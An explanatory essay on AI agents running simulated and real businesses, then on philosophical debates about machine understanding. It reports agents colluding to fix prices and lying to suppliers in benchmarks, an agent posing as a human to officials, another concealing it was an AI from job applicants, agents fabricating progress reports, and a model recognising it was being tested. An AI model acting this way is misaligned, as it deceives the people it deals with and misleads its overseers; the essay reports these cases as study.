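In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can trade and cooperate, but each has its own score. GPT-6 Sol won three of its four games against Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. Some earlier Claude models fixed prices with their rivals. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes how Opus 4.6 coordinated a price increase to $3 for bottled water and directed competitors to expensive suppliers. Opus 5 proposed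 or joined cartels in all six of its games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so it could dictate the competitor's prices.

The instructions for Vending-Bench 2 tell the agent that it will be judged only on its final bank balance, which may encourage this behaviour. But Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Astra, the model with the highest score, never lied.

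Lying may also be more profitable in the simulation than in a real business, because the suppliers are language models too. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) points out that a simulated supplier can reward an agent for unrealistic promises. Some of the profit may therefore come from finding suppliers that are easy to fool.

### Agents that neglect their shops

Two newer tests compare agents with a fixed rule, and one also has a better human comparison. In *MerchantBench*, Shi, Tao and colleagues (2026) had agents run an online shop for 365 simulated days, using a year of demand data for 98,843 real products on 1688, a Chinese wholesale site.

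The shop holds no stock. When a customer orders, the shop pays a supplier at once but receives the customer's money only after delivery, so a sudden increase in sales can use up its cash. Refunds and bad reviews come later and can lower the shop's rating, which reduces demand for everything it sells.

Shi and colleagues tested eight models with two programs for running agents. ReAct is minimal, while Hermes adds tools for planning, memory and writing code. The researchers ran each of the 16 combinations three times, for 48 runs in total. Three people with no experience of online retail did the same job. Each day, the fixed rule removed inactive products and those with supply problems, and replaced them with products from a daily market report.

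Every operator started with 3,000 yuan, including a deposit. The table shows averages for some of the operators. "Activity" is the share of twice-daily decision periods in which the operator did something during its least active 30 days.

| Operator | Final assets (yuan) | Activity | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 217,610 | 100% | 8,311 |
| Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes | 59,460 | 22% | 1,366 |
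| GPT-5.6 Sol with Hermes | 52,930 | 66% | 4,831 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with ReAct | 40,890 | 99% | 7,257 |
| Fixed rule | 24,480 | 100% | 3,236 |

The best combination earned 27.3% as much as the people did. Three people is a small sample, but they were beginners, so experienced traders might well have done better. The models date from mid-2026, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

Many agents gradually stopped looking after their shops. With ReAct, Qwen3.7-Max acted in 68% of decision periods in the first quarter and 23% in the last. It spent more of its remaining effort checking on suppliers and less looking for new products. In one run, Kimi K2.6 concluded on day 104 that its shop could not recover, although it still had useful options. It then did nothing in 355 of the remaining 523 decision periods.

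Other agents kept working from a false belief. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 decided that removing weak products would send more customers to the rest. In the simulation, each product attracts customers independently, so this only reduced sales. The shop went from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. In another run, Qwen3.7-Max misremembered day 285 as the end of the year and stopped filling empty slots. It noticed the mistake only when the simulation continued past that day. Both agents had memory tools, which may have preserved wrong conclusions that the agents would otherwise have lost.

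### A software company and a group of online stores

CEO-Bench tests a wider range of decisions. The agent runs a fictional software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It has 34 tools for setting prices, advertising, funding research and negotiating with large clients, and it can write programs to analyse the company's records. The run ends if the company's cash falls below zero.

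The simulation contains 26 groups of customers, and the agent cannot see how satisfied they are or how much they would pay. The agent has to infer this from sales, cancellations and complaints. Some decisions also have drawbacks that appear later. For example, general product improvements attract customers, but they help competitors catch up faster than improvements aimed at one group do.

Each model had three runs. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished any run with more than $1 million, and none did so consistently. All the models earned less than a baseline that followed fixed rules. Chen and colleagues found that Opus 4.8 tried many things early, then became more passive once it had built up some cash. It gained more customers than Fable 5 at first but later lost all of them, while Fable 5 kept adjusting its strategy and held on to a smaller group.

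*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of suppliers that are too easy to persuade by having fixed rules determine what price each supplier offers and whether it accepts a deal. A language model only puts the decision into words. The agent starts with 100,000 yuan and can run up to four online stores for a year. About a quarter of the suppliers are fraudulent. Most actions take simulated time, such as 30 minutes to send a message, so the agent has to prioritize within a ten-hour day.

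GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most of 18 models, finishing with an average of 1.43 million yuan over five runs, even though it ranked 16th at avoiding fraud. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at both bargaining and avoiding fraud but made only a middling profit. Four models went bankrupt in some of their runs.

Fan and colleagues also measured whether agents got better at bargaining during the year, using 8,647 cases in which an agent bought the same item again from the same honest supplier. Sixteen of the 18 models showed no clear sign of getting lower prices over time. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max-Preview improved the most, but Alibaba's Qwen team also designed the test.

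### Whether profit shows strategy or persistence

A high profit could come from good planning or from doing ordinary jobs reliably every day. The MerchantBench results suggest that persistence alone is not enough to earn one. With ReAct, GPT-5.6 Sol stayed active all year and took almost as many actions as the people, but finished with less than a fifth of their assets. Qwen3.7-Max earned more with far fewer actions, though its results varied widely between runs.

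The people seem to have done better partly because they changed what they sold. As they made money, they tried more expensive products, and went back to cheaper ones when the results were disappointing. Their products also matched seasonal demand better as the year went on. In June, the average product they listed was in more demand than 56% of the catalogue, and by December this had risen above 80%. The fixed rule stayed near 50%, and the agents improved less, or less consistently, than the people.

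Comparing an agent with a fixed rule is a good test of how much the agent's own strategy adds, because the rule is perfectly persistent and never reconsiders anything. Ten of the 16 combinations in MerchantBench beat the rule, the best by a factor of 2.4, but none did in CEO-Bench. The comparison may be a little unfair to the agents, since people who write a rule for their own simulation may know things about it that an agent has to discover. Still, an agent that earns less than a simple rule has not shown that its planning is worth much.

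This is also why a large return can be misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol multiplied its money by 14 in E-Commerce Bench, but the fixed rule in MerchantBench multiplied its starting money by eight. A 14-fold return would be much more impressive in a market where a simple rule barely broke even.

### Learning the rules of a simulation

A simulated market follows formulas, and an agent can profit by working them out. In MerchantBench, the expected number of orders for a product is proportional to

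(p / p₀)^(−ε)

where p is the shop's price, p₀ is a reference price and ε measures how sensitive customers are to price. The agent does not know ε but could estimate it by trying two prices. If a 10% price rise cuts orders from 100 to 83, for example, ε is about 2.

Ignoring refunds and fines, the most profitable price for a product that costs c is then

p = c × ε / (ε − 1)

or twice the cost when ε is 2. GPT-5.6 Sol used a simpler formula for its first products in one version of the test. It charged 70% more than the cost, or 6 yuan more if that was higher, and rounded up to a price ending in 0.9. A 70% markup is ideal only if ε is about 2.4, and products differ.

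Finding such patterns is a real business skill. In the first Vending-Bench, Sonnet noticed that sales rose at weekends, but the human player did not. The skill is more useful in a simulation, though, because a real market doesn't follow the same formula all year. A model trained on one of these tests could also learn the answers in advance. The public code for MerchantBench and E-Commerce Bench makes such training easier, though it also lets other researchers check the results.

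Knowing how a benchmark works does not guarantee a good score. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 realised it was taking Vending-Bench 2 and remembered from the original paper that each product had a reference price, usual sales and a sensitivity to price. But it placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices, bargained weakly and came 12th.

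Fable 5.2 also suspected that a supplier's closure was a trap and that customers' complaints were test questions. It was partly right, since the designers had planned for both. These suspicions make its score harder to interpret, because an agent that thinks its customers are imaginary may treat real ones differently.

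## Language models running real shops and companies

Real customers do not follow a formula, and mistakes in a real business cost real money. Since 2025, companies have let agents run an office shop, a boutique in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. People sometimes say that an AI has "founded a business" in such cases, which could mean four different things:

- **Registering it**: setting up the legal entity, signing the lease, and getting permits and a bank account.
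- **Choosing what it does**: deciding what to sell and to whom.
- **Running it**: ordering, pricing, hiring and dealing with customers.
- **Making it pay**: earning more than it spends.

Registering a company, choosing what it does and running it profitably are separate tasks. A person can register a company in an afternoon without knowing what it will sell, and a manager can make someone else's shop profitable without having founded anything. Choosing what a business does comes closest to what Turing called initiative. Long-range planning shows mainly in running the business and making a profit.

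### Claude's office shop

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, in an experiment called Project Vend. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers through Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs employees restocked the shelves and, without Claudius knowing, also acted as the wholesaler.

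Anthropic reports that the shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes at a loss, and people easily talked it into discounts. An employee pointed out that almost all its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount. Claudius agreed, announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, and was offering them again within days. Of its mistakes, this one bears most on planning, because Claudius had recognised the problem and chosen a remedy but did not stick to it.

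On 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning, it told customers that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It returned to normal after writing notes about an invented meeting in which security had explained that it was all an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode, but the episode suggests that an agent's self-model can fail during a long job, even when the underlying model normally describes itself correctly as an AI.

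Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of the shop experiment, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius, the agent running the shop, could now see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers through a web browser and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic told it to check prices and delivery times before promising anything, and added a second agent as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled.

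Loss-making weeks mostly disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. The models, tools and instructions all changed, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from better models. Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among the most effective changes. If Anthropic is right, people did part of the planning, because they noticed a recurring mistake and wrote the procedure that prevented it.

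Claudius also still needed people to catch its mistakes. It was ready to agree a fixed price for a future delivery of onions until an employee pointed out that a 1958 law bans such contracts. It also tried to recruit a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

### Andon Market

For a larger trial, Andon Labs then signed a three-year lease, at $7,500 a month, on a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. It put $100,000 in an account and told an agent called Luna to make a profit. The AI executive Mustafa Suleyman has proposed a test in which an AI must turn the same sum into $1 million. Most accounts say the shop, Andon Market, opened on 1 April 2026, though The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) gives 10 April.

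Luna decided to sell books, candles, art prints, games and snacks, a range it described as "high tech meets slow life". It designed the brand, set the prices and opening hours, and found painters and a contractor. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), it held about 20 job interviews of 5 to 15 minutes each. It rejected students of physics and computer science because they had no retail experience. It hired two people at first and later managed three.

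Andon Labs signed the lease for Luna's shop and, as Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* reports, obtained the permits. NBC News adds that the company opened Luna's bank and email accounts and approves large purchases. Andon Labs also gave Luna its first priorities, which were to hire someone, decide what to sell and order stock. Luna decided what kind of shop it would be, but people decided to open one, where to put it and what to do first. Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay.

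Some of Luna's early mistakes were very basic. It failed to arrange staff for the opening, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts*. NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees* reports that the shop closed for three days because nobody was scheduled to work. Luna also ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. The scheduling mistake is the most relevant to planning, because an opening has a known date and obviously requires staff.

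Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the opening, on Claude Opus 4.8 when it recommended dismissing an employee, and on Claude Fable 5 during an incident in July. The founders had planned to switch to better models as companies released them. The results therefore do not measure any one model, and each new model took over the existing stock, staff and lease.

### How much of the loss was rent

Published reports disagree on how much money Luna lost. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which relies on a New York Times report, describes Luna as "down $62,000" after about four months. NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* cites Time's report that the balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, a loss of $38,814.

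The two figures are unlikely to both be right. If Luna had lost $62,000, it would have had $38,000 left, and its balance would then have had to rise by about $23,000 in roughly a month. But Luna estimated the shop's revenue at only $6,000 to $8,000 a month, according to Observer. Most likely, $62,000 was the amount left and someone reported it as the amount lost.

| Reported loss | Rent over the same period | Rent as a share of the loss |
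|---|---|---|
| $62,000 in four months | $30,000 | 48% |
| $38,814 in five months | $37,500 | 97% |

On the more plausible figure, rent could explain almost the whole loss, but only if Luna's account pays it. Luna told Sherwood News that the shop's margin covers the rent. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports instead that the project's backers will cover rent and operations for three years. If they pay the rent from another account, it explains none of the fall in Luna's balance, and the shop cost them about $76,000 in total over five months.

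Luna also estimated operating costs of about $14,300 a month, which is $6,300 to $8,300 more than its estimated revenue. Over five months, the shortfall would be $31,500 to $41,500, which fits the smaller loss. If the $14,300 includes rent, the other costs are $6,800 a month, and the shop roughly breaks even before rent.

The bank balance is an imperfect measure of performance because it leaves out unsold stock and includes one-off costs such as shelving. About $13,000 had gone by late April. If that figure also measures cash, the account lost about $6,500 a month after that. At that rate, the remaining $61,186 would last a little over nine months, well short of the end of the lease.

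KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported in April that Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. The shop did not make a profit in that time. A producer from radio station KQED visited the shop for a December report, *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, but the latest reported balance is still the one from August.

### The forgotten handbook

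In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee, and said it knew of no earlier case of an AI manager doing so. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* gives the fullest account of what led to the decision.

Luna had written an employee handbook months earlier, after someone asked whether the shop had basic workplace rules. Under its attendance policy, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a written warning, and further lateness could lead to dismissal. Luna then lost track of the handbook and excused the employee every time. On one occasion it told them not to rush because the shop was always quiet at that hour. The later steps were as follows:

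1. Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the handbook.
2. Luna found it and proposed a verbal warning.
3. Andon Labs told Luna that formal conversations with the employee had already taken place, and asked it to consider whether the job really suited them.
4. Luna recommended dismissal.
5. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

Profile.ru's *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека* reports that Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, admitted that the question in the third step was leading. The dismissal is therefore weak evidence that an agent can decide on its own to fire someone. It is better evidence about planning, because Luna had made a rule for this situation and did not apply it until a person intervened.

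Luna was much quicker to find a replacement. Barmann (2026) reports in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that Luna recommended a possibly underqualified candidate who had missed their first interview. A stronger model did not make Luna stricter about lateness either. In the July incident, when Luna was running on Fable 5, an employee opened the shop 91 minutes late and Luna recorded "no issue".

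### A café and a company staffed by agents

In spring 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm run by an AI agent called Mona, which hired two baristas. The café had about 10,000 kronor ($1,068) in sales in its first week, according to Observer. Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the kitchen had no stove. It then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, but staff pointed out that they would probably explode.

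Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes another example. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the café's fresh sandwiches. This was at least an attempt to revise a plan in response to results. Canned tomatoes keep longer, but the new plan didn't account for why the café needed fresh ones.

Mona also posed as an Andon Labs employee when it applied for an alcohol licence, because it believed officials would give a person priority. Luna had chosen not to tell some job applicants that it was an AI, reasoning that telling them would put off good candidates. Both agents predicted how people would react and chose their actions accordingly, which is part of planning, but here it led them to mislead people.

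In 2025, the journalist Evan Ratliff set up HurumoAI, an attempt to staff a whole company with AI agents as executives and employees. The agents built a working web app called Sloth Surf, which procrastinates online on the user's behalf. But they also made up progress reports, including accounts of user testing that never happened. False reports like these are especially harmful to long-range planning, because the next decision may depend on work that nobody has done.

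### Firms without employees

A Financial Times article that The Irish Times republished in November 2026 describes start-ups with few or no employees. One already had a drug in animal testing. Helena Gagern, who runs a fund for start-ups, spoke to that company's founder and said agents had driven everything, including the choice of disease. If that is accurate, this is the strongest evidence among these cases that an agent can choose what a company does. But the account is second-hand, and the article does not include what the founder asked for or how many of the agents' suggestions he rejected.

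In another case, two founders in Helsinki who had built two automated biology laboratories told an agent to build a third. The agent is managing a budget of about $500,000, buying instruments and instructing contractors. The job is substantial, but the founders set the goal and supplied what they had learned from building the first two.

A London start-up consists of only its founder and his partner, who each have five screens above their desks showing agents at work. The company has no employees, but the two still have to supervise the agents themselves, and the founder warns that it can be exhausting to keep checking the agents' work and giving them new tasks.

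The article does not give profit figures for any of these firms. Gagern says some companies have made tens of millions in their first year without venture capital, but does not say that they have no employees.

| Business | Registering it | Choosing what it does | Running it | Making it pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | People | People chose an office shop, and Claudius chose the stock | Claudius, with frequent human help | Losses at first, then few loss-making weeks |
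| Andon Market | People | People chose a shop, and Luna chose the concept and stock | Luna, with employees and prompting from Andon Labs | No profit by August 2026 |
| Stockholm café | People, though Mona applied for an alcohol licence | People chose a café, and Mona ordered the supplies | Mona, with two baristas | Early sales reported, but no profit figure |
| HurumoAI | A person | Ratliff, with his agents | Agents, with Ratliff supervising | No reported profit |
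| Firms without employees | People | Founders, though agents reportedly chose one firm's disease | Agents, with founders supervising | No figures for these firms |

Agents did the most in running these businesses. None of them started a business without a person first deciding that there should be one.

### Why the shops struggled

Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's problems came from training it to be helpful, which led it to treat customers as a friend would. Luna's treatment of its staff fits this explanation. It approved every request for time off, even when this meant closing the shop, and responded to 27 late arrivals with some version of "no worries". But the training does not make Claude models lenient in every role. In Vending-Bench, where they were told that only the final balance counted, some lied to suppliers and fixed prices. An agent's leniency may therefore depend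 heavily on its instructions and on whom it is dealing with.

Andon Labs says poor memory is one of the biggest causes of Luna's mistakes. Kaia Rivera, who works in the shop, told The New York Times that Luna forgets things and that she has to "boss the boss". Forgetting explains why Luna did not enforce the handbook, but not why, once it had found the handbook, it proposed only a verbal warning when the policy allowed a written one.

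Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that the company's agents handled small tasks well but struggled with long-term planning and general judgement, and that none had made a meaningful profit despite regular human intervention. This was the company's own impression, and the models are now much better. It is also hard to tell bad planning from bad memory by watching a shop. An agent that brings back a discount it had abolished may have forgotten the decision, or may have remembered it but given in to the next customer. Reminding the agent of the decision with each new customer would help to distinguish the two.

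These weaknesses explain particular mistakes better than they explain the size of Andon Market's loss. If the shop took in $8,000 a month and opened for eight hours a day, its sales would average about $33 an hour. If each of the 27 late arrivals had kept it closed for 90 minutes, it would have lost about $1,350 in sales, which is less than a week's rent.

The location may matter much more. Andon Labs chose the premises before Luna chose what to sell, and the rent is about equal to the shop's monthly revenue. The shop would need to roughly double its sales to cover its estimated costs, which a good human manager might also fail to do.

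On the other hand, news coverage gave the shop free publicity that few new boutiques get. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Labs page written in Luna's voice, acknowledges that novelty brings people in only once. Luna was also free to choose products that suited the rent. An employee told Pirate Wires (2026) that he was more concerned about Luna's failure to make money than about the dismissal. The rent partly excuses the loss, but Luna has not shown that it can find a business that would make money at that address.

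### What a fair comparison would need

Nobody ran a similar shop with a human manager at the same time. Losing money for five months is not unusual for a new shop, which has to pay for fittings and stock before it has regular customers. About a fifth of new American businesses close within a year, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, but Andon Market's survival cannot be compared with that figure because its owners intend to keep it open for the whole lease whether or not it makes money. The closest comparison comes from the simulated shops in MerchantBench, where human beginners did far better than the agents.

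A controlled trial would randomly assign similar shops to agents and to human managers, with the same starting money, rent and number of staff. The human managers should work remotely, through the same cameras, phone and messages, so that the trial compares decisions without giving humans the advantage of being physically present. Either customers should not know which shops an AI manages, or every shop should get similar publicity. The researchers would have to use the same model throughout, record each time a person helped an agent, and count the cost of running the model. A third group of shops could follow a fixed rule for ordering and pricing, as in MerchantBench.

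The trial would also need many shops, because profits vary for reasons that have nothing to do with the manager. For a simple comparison of two groups, with the usual statistical standards, the number of shops needed in each group is roughly

n = 16 × (s / d)²

where s is the standard deviation of profits among similar shops and d is the difference the researchers want to be able to detect. If annual profits had a standard deviation of $40,000 and the researchers wanted to detect a difference of $20,000, they would need 64 shops in each group. With $100,000 for each shop, two groups would require $12.8 million. Vending machines would be far cheaper, and Andon Labs already has experience of running them in several offices.

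## Whether creativity, self-reflection and planning require understanding

Luna wrote a staff handbook and then failed to apply it. This could mean that it never understood the rules, or only that it forgot them. Some philosophers think a program would understand nothing even if it ran the shop perfectly.

### The Chinese room

The best-known argument for this view is in Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), which responded to Yale researchers whose programs answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man receives a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. A program could answer that he had not eaten the hamburger, although the story does not mention this. Supporters claimed that the program literally understood the story.

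Searle imagines himself alone in a locked room with a large stock of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese and can recognise the symbols only by their shapes. People outside pass in more symbols, and a rule book in English tells him which symbols to pass back. Without knowing it, he is answering questions about a story. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's, but he does not understand a word. He concludes that a computer running the same program does not understand Chinese either, because it has nothing that he lacks.

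The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the reasoning roughly like this:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that gives an understanding of Chinese to any system that runs it.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

"Strong AI" is Searle's name for the view that running the right program is enough for understanding. He later gave a more general version of the argument, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* reproduces. In plainer words:

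1. Programs are formal, meaning that they handle symbols according to their shape alone.
2. Minds have contents. A thought about hamburgers is about hamburgers.
3. Rules for handling symbols are not enough to give the symbols meaning.
4. Therefore running a program is not enough for having a mind.

Searle used the Chinese room as evidence for the third premise. He thought that people are thinking machines, and that an artificial one might be possible if it had the same causal powers as a brain. But he argued that a program could not supply those powers by itself.

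According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and the stock of symbols, and the whole system may understand Chinese even though he does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and symbols and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system but still would not know which symbol meant "hamburger".

The philosophers David Cole and Ned Block replied that this might create a second speaker inside the same head. If someone asked in Chinese how tall the speaker was or what they had eaten for breakfast, the program would determine the answers, and they would not be Searle's. His own ignorance of Chinese therefore does not show that nothing in the room understands it. This objection seems right, but it gives no positive reason to think that anything in the room does understand Chinese.

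Defenders of the robot reply accept that the room lacks understanding and propose connecting it to the world. A computer inside a robot could see hamburgers through a camera and pick them up, which might give its symbols a meaning. Searle answered by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the robot's arms, but to him they are still meaningless shapes. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that a man with a rule book may be the wrong kind of connection between a symbol and a hamburger, and that it does not follow that every connection would fail.

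Both of Searle's answers depend on a strong intuition about what it would be like to be the man. Paul and Patricia Churchland compared Searle to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and decides that light cannot be an electromagnetic wave. The magnet does produce waves, but at a frequency far too low for anyone to see. Running a modern language model by hand would also be extremely slow. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 200 billion arithmetic operations to produce one token, so a person doing one operation per second would take more than 6,000 years to produce it. Nobody has reliable intuitions about such a process, which weakens Searle's evidence but does not prove his conclusion false.

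### What the room would show about the three capacities

Searle grants that the Chinese room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. If his argument succeeds, it shows that a machine could produce new ideas, plan well and describe itself accurately without understanding what it is doing. It cannot show that a machine will fail at these tasks, because it assumes good performance from the start.

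Turing once wrote a chess program for a person to carry out on paper. The person did not need to know how to play chess, but a checkmate reached this way would still be a checkmate. Likewise, if Searle carried out by hand the program that produced the unit distance disproof, the proof would be just as new and correct. The person in Searle's Chinese room could also manage a shop by following a program, ordering stock in May because of sales forecast for July, and the shop would spend and take in real money.

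The room could report on itself. Suppose one rule requires Searle to count his remaining sheets of paper and, when there are fewer than 100, pass out a Chinese sentence meaning "I am running out of paper". The report would be accurate and would depend on the state it described, but Searle would not know that he had made it.

Searle compared programs that imitate understanding to a computer simulation of a storm, which leaves nobody wet. But a simulated calculation gives a real answer, and a simulated proof is a proof. In their results, creativity and planning seem more like calculation. Searle and his critics disagree about whether understanding is more like calculation or more like a storm.

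### The octopus on the cable

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a riskier argument, because it predicts that some machines will fail. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, distinguish the form of language, such as marks on a page, from its meaning. They define meaning as a relation

M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions and I is the set of things that speakers intend to communicate. To understand an expression is to work out the intent behind it. Most intents concern something outside language, as when someone asks a friend to open a window. A system that has seen only expressions has seen only one side of the relation, so Bender and Koller argue that it cannot learn the other.

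Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers who live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict how one speaker will reply to the other. Eventually it cuts the cable and takes that speaker's place. It manages small talk quite well. When the other speaker describes a coconut catapult and asks for improvements, it can get by with "Cool idea, great job!" But when she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to say. GPT-2, a 2019 language model, answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller asked it a similar question.

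Models now give useful answers to much harder practical questions, so the prediction looks wrong for current systems. Supporters can reply that these systems do not learn from form alone. Developers reward them for correct answers, and many of the systems also train on pictures or run programs and observe the results. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) made this point early, saying that the argument does not justify strong predictions about models whose training includes more than predicting text. It adds that, even for a model trained only on text, the central claim does not by itself imply that the model will fail at tasks carried out entirely in language.

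*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarises a formal result that supports a limited version of Bender and Koller's claim. Some texts contain assertions, such as a line of code stating that two expressions have the same value. In sufficiently simple languages, a learner can use these assertions to act as though it knew what every expression meant. When an expression's value can change with context, this may be impossible for any program. Ordinary language is full of such expressions, including "here" and "she". But the result concerns perfect imitation, and an imperfect learner could still be very good.

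Other researchers dispute the claim that form contains too little information. Piantadosi and Hill hold that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, which text can teach. People born blind similarly learn what animals look like through language, and their knowledge mostly agrees with sighted people's but differs on colour. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) cites evidence that the vectors language models use for words can be mapped onto vectors from vision models accurately enough to retrieve the right visual concept. This suggests that text preserves much of the structure of the visible world, but it does not show that a text-only model could match the two sets of vectors by itself.

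Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply differently, by appealing to the history of a word's use. Suppose Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with proving that arithmetic is incomplete. If Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false, but it is still about Peano. The name refers to Peano because Luke got it from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. Ants that happened to trace the same letters in the sand would not refer to anyone. A model's training text has the same kind of history as Luke's sentence, so the model's words may refer too, provided that the model counts as a member of the community.

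This is a good reply to the claim that a model's words cannot be about anything. But Luke can refer to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him, so a model whose words refer to things might still understand very little.

### Competence without comprehension

Searle and Bender treat understanding as a prerequisite for genuine competence. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett argued instead that competence usually comes first and that comprehension is built out of it.

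His main example is evolution. Natural selection produced wings without knowing any aerodynamics, and termites build elaborate mounds although no termite has a plan of the mound. Turing did something similar by breaking arithmetic into steps so simple that a machine could carry them out without knowing what a number is. In both cases, processes that understand nothing produce results that people had assumed required an intelligent designer.

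Dennett described several stages between a termite and a human engineer. The simplest creatures have fixed behaviour, and natural selection removes those whose behaviour works poorly. Others try things and repeat what works. Some can first test an action in an internal model, so they can reject a bad idea without being harmed by it. People also have thinking tools such as words, diagrams and arithmetic, which let them examine their own reasons and explain them to others. Each stage adds new competences, and for Dennett comprehension consists of having enough of them.

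AlphaGo fits the third stage within Go, since it rejected bad moves by searching ahead. A language model that writes out a plan and criticises it uses tools from the fourth stage. On Dennett's view, such a model can understand a subject partly, or in some respects and not others. Searle allowed that people can understand a language partly, as he understood German, but he insisted that computers understood nothing.

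Searle thought that this kind of theory refutes itself, because it seems to imply that a thermostat has beliefs. Dennett's defenders can answer that a thermostat has almost none of the relevant competences. They can also argue that if understanding made no difference to what a creature could do, natural selection could not have favoured creatures that had it, and it would be hard to explain why people have it.

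A practical advantage of Dennett's view is that researchers can test it by finding out which competences a system has and how well they fit together. In people, related competences tend to occur together. For example, someone who can explain what a sonnet is can usually recognise one. A machine may have some of these competences without the others.

### A board inside a network

The best-known evidence that a network can learn more than surface patterns comes from the board game Othello. Players place discs on a 64-square grid and turn over any opposing discs they trap in a line. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves, such as "E3, D3, C4". They never showed it a board or told it the rules. It learned to suggest legal moves almost every time, even in games with openings left out of its training.

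The researchers then trained classifiers to read the state of each square from the model's activations. The best were wrong on about 2% of squares, compared with about 25% for classifiers trained on a network with random weights. To test whether the model used this information, they changed its activations to represent a board with one disc flipped. The model then suggested moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could reach that board.

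This is strong evidence against the idea that predicting sequences can teach only which symbols tend to follow which. The model resembles the octopus in some ways, since it was trained only on messages about a board and inferred the state of the board from them. But a list of Othello moves determines the position exactly, whereas ordinary text leaves out most of the situation it describes. Keyon Vafa and colleagues later trained a model on taxi routes in Manhattan, and it gave almost perfect directions. But the map implied by those directions contained streets that do not exist, and the model's performance dropped sharply when the researchers forced it to take detours.

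*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025), named after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great, tested whether seven models could define and use 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they misjudged whether something was an example of it roughly 27% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing (a scaled error score of 55%, where guessing would score 100%). In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, supplied a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly said that it did not rhyme.

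Exams work for people because people misunderstand things in fairly predictable ways, so a few good questions reveal most misunderstandings. The study shows that a correct definition from a model is weaker evidence of understanding than the same definition from a student. It does not show that models have no understanding, since people also misapply concepts they can define, and GPT-4o recognised its mistake. The models tested are now old, and newer ones that reason before answering may well be more consistent.

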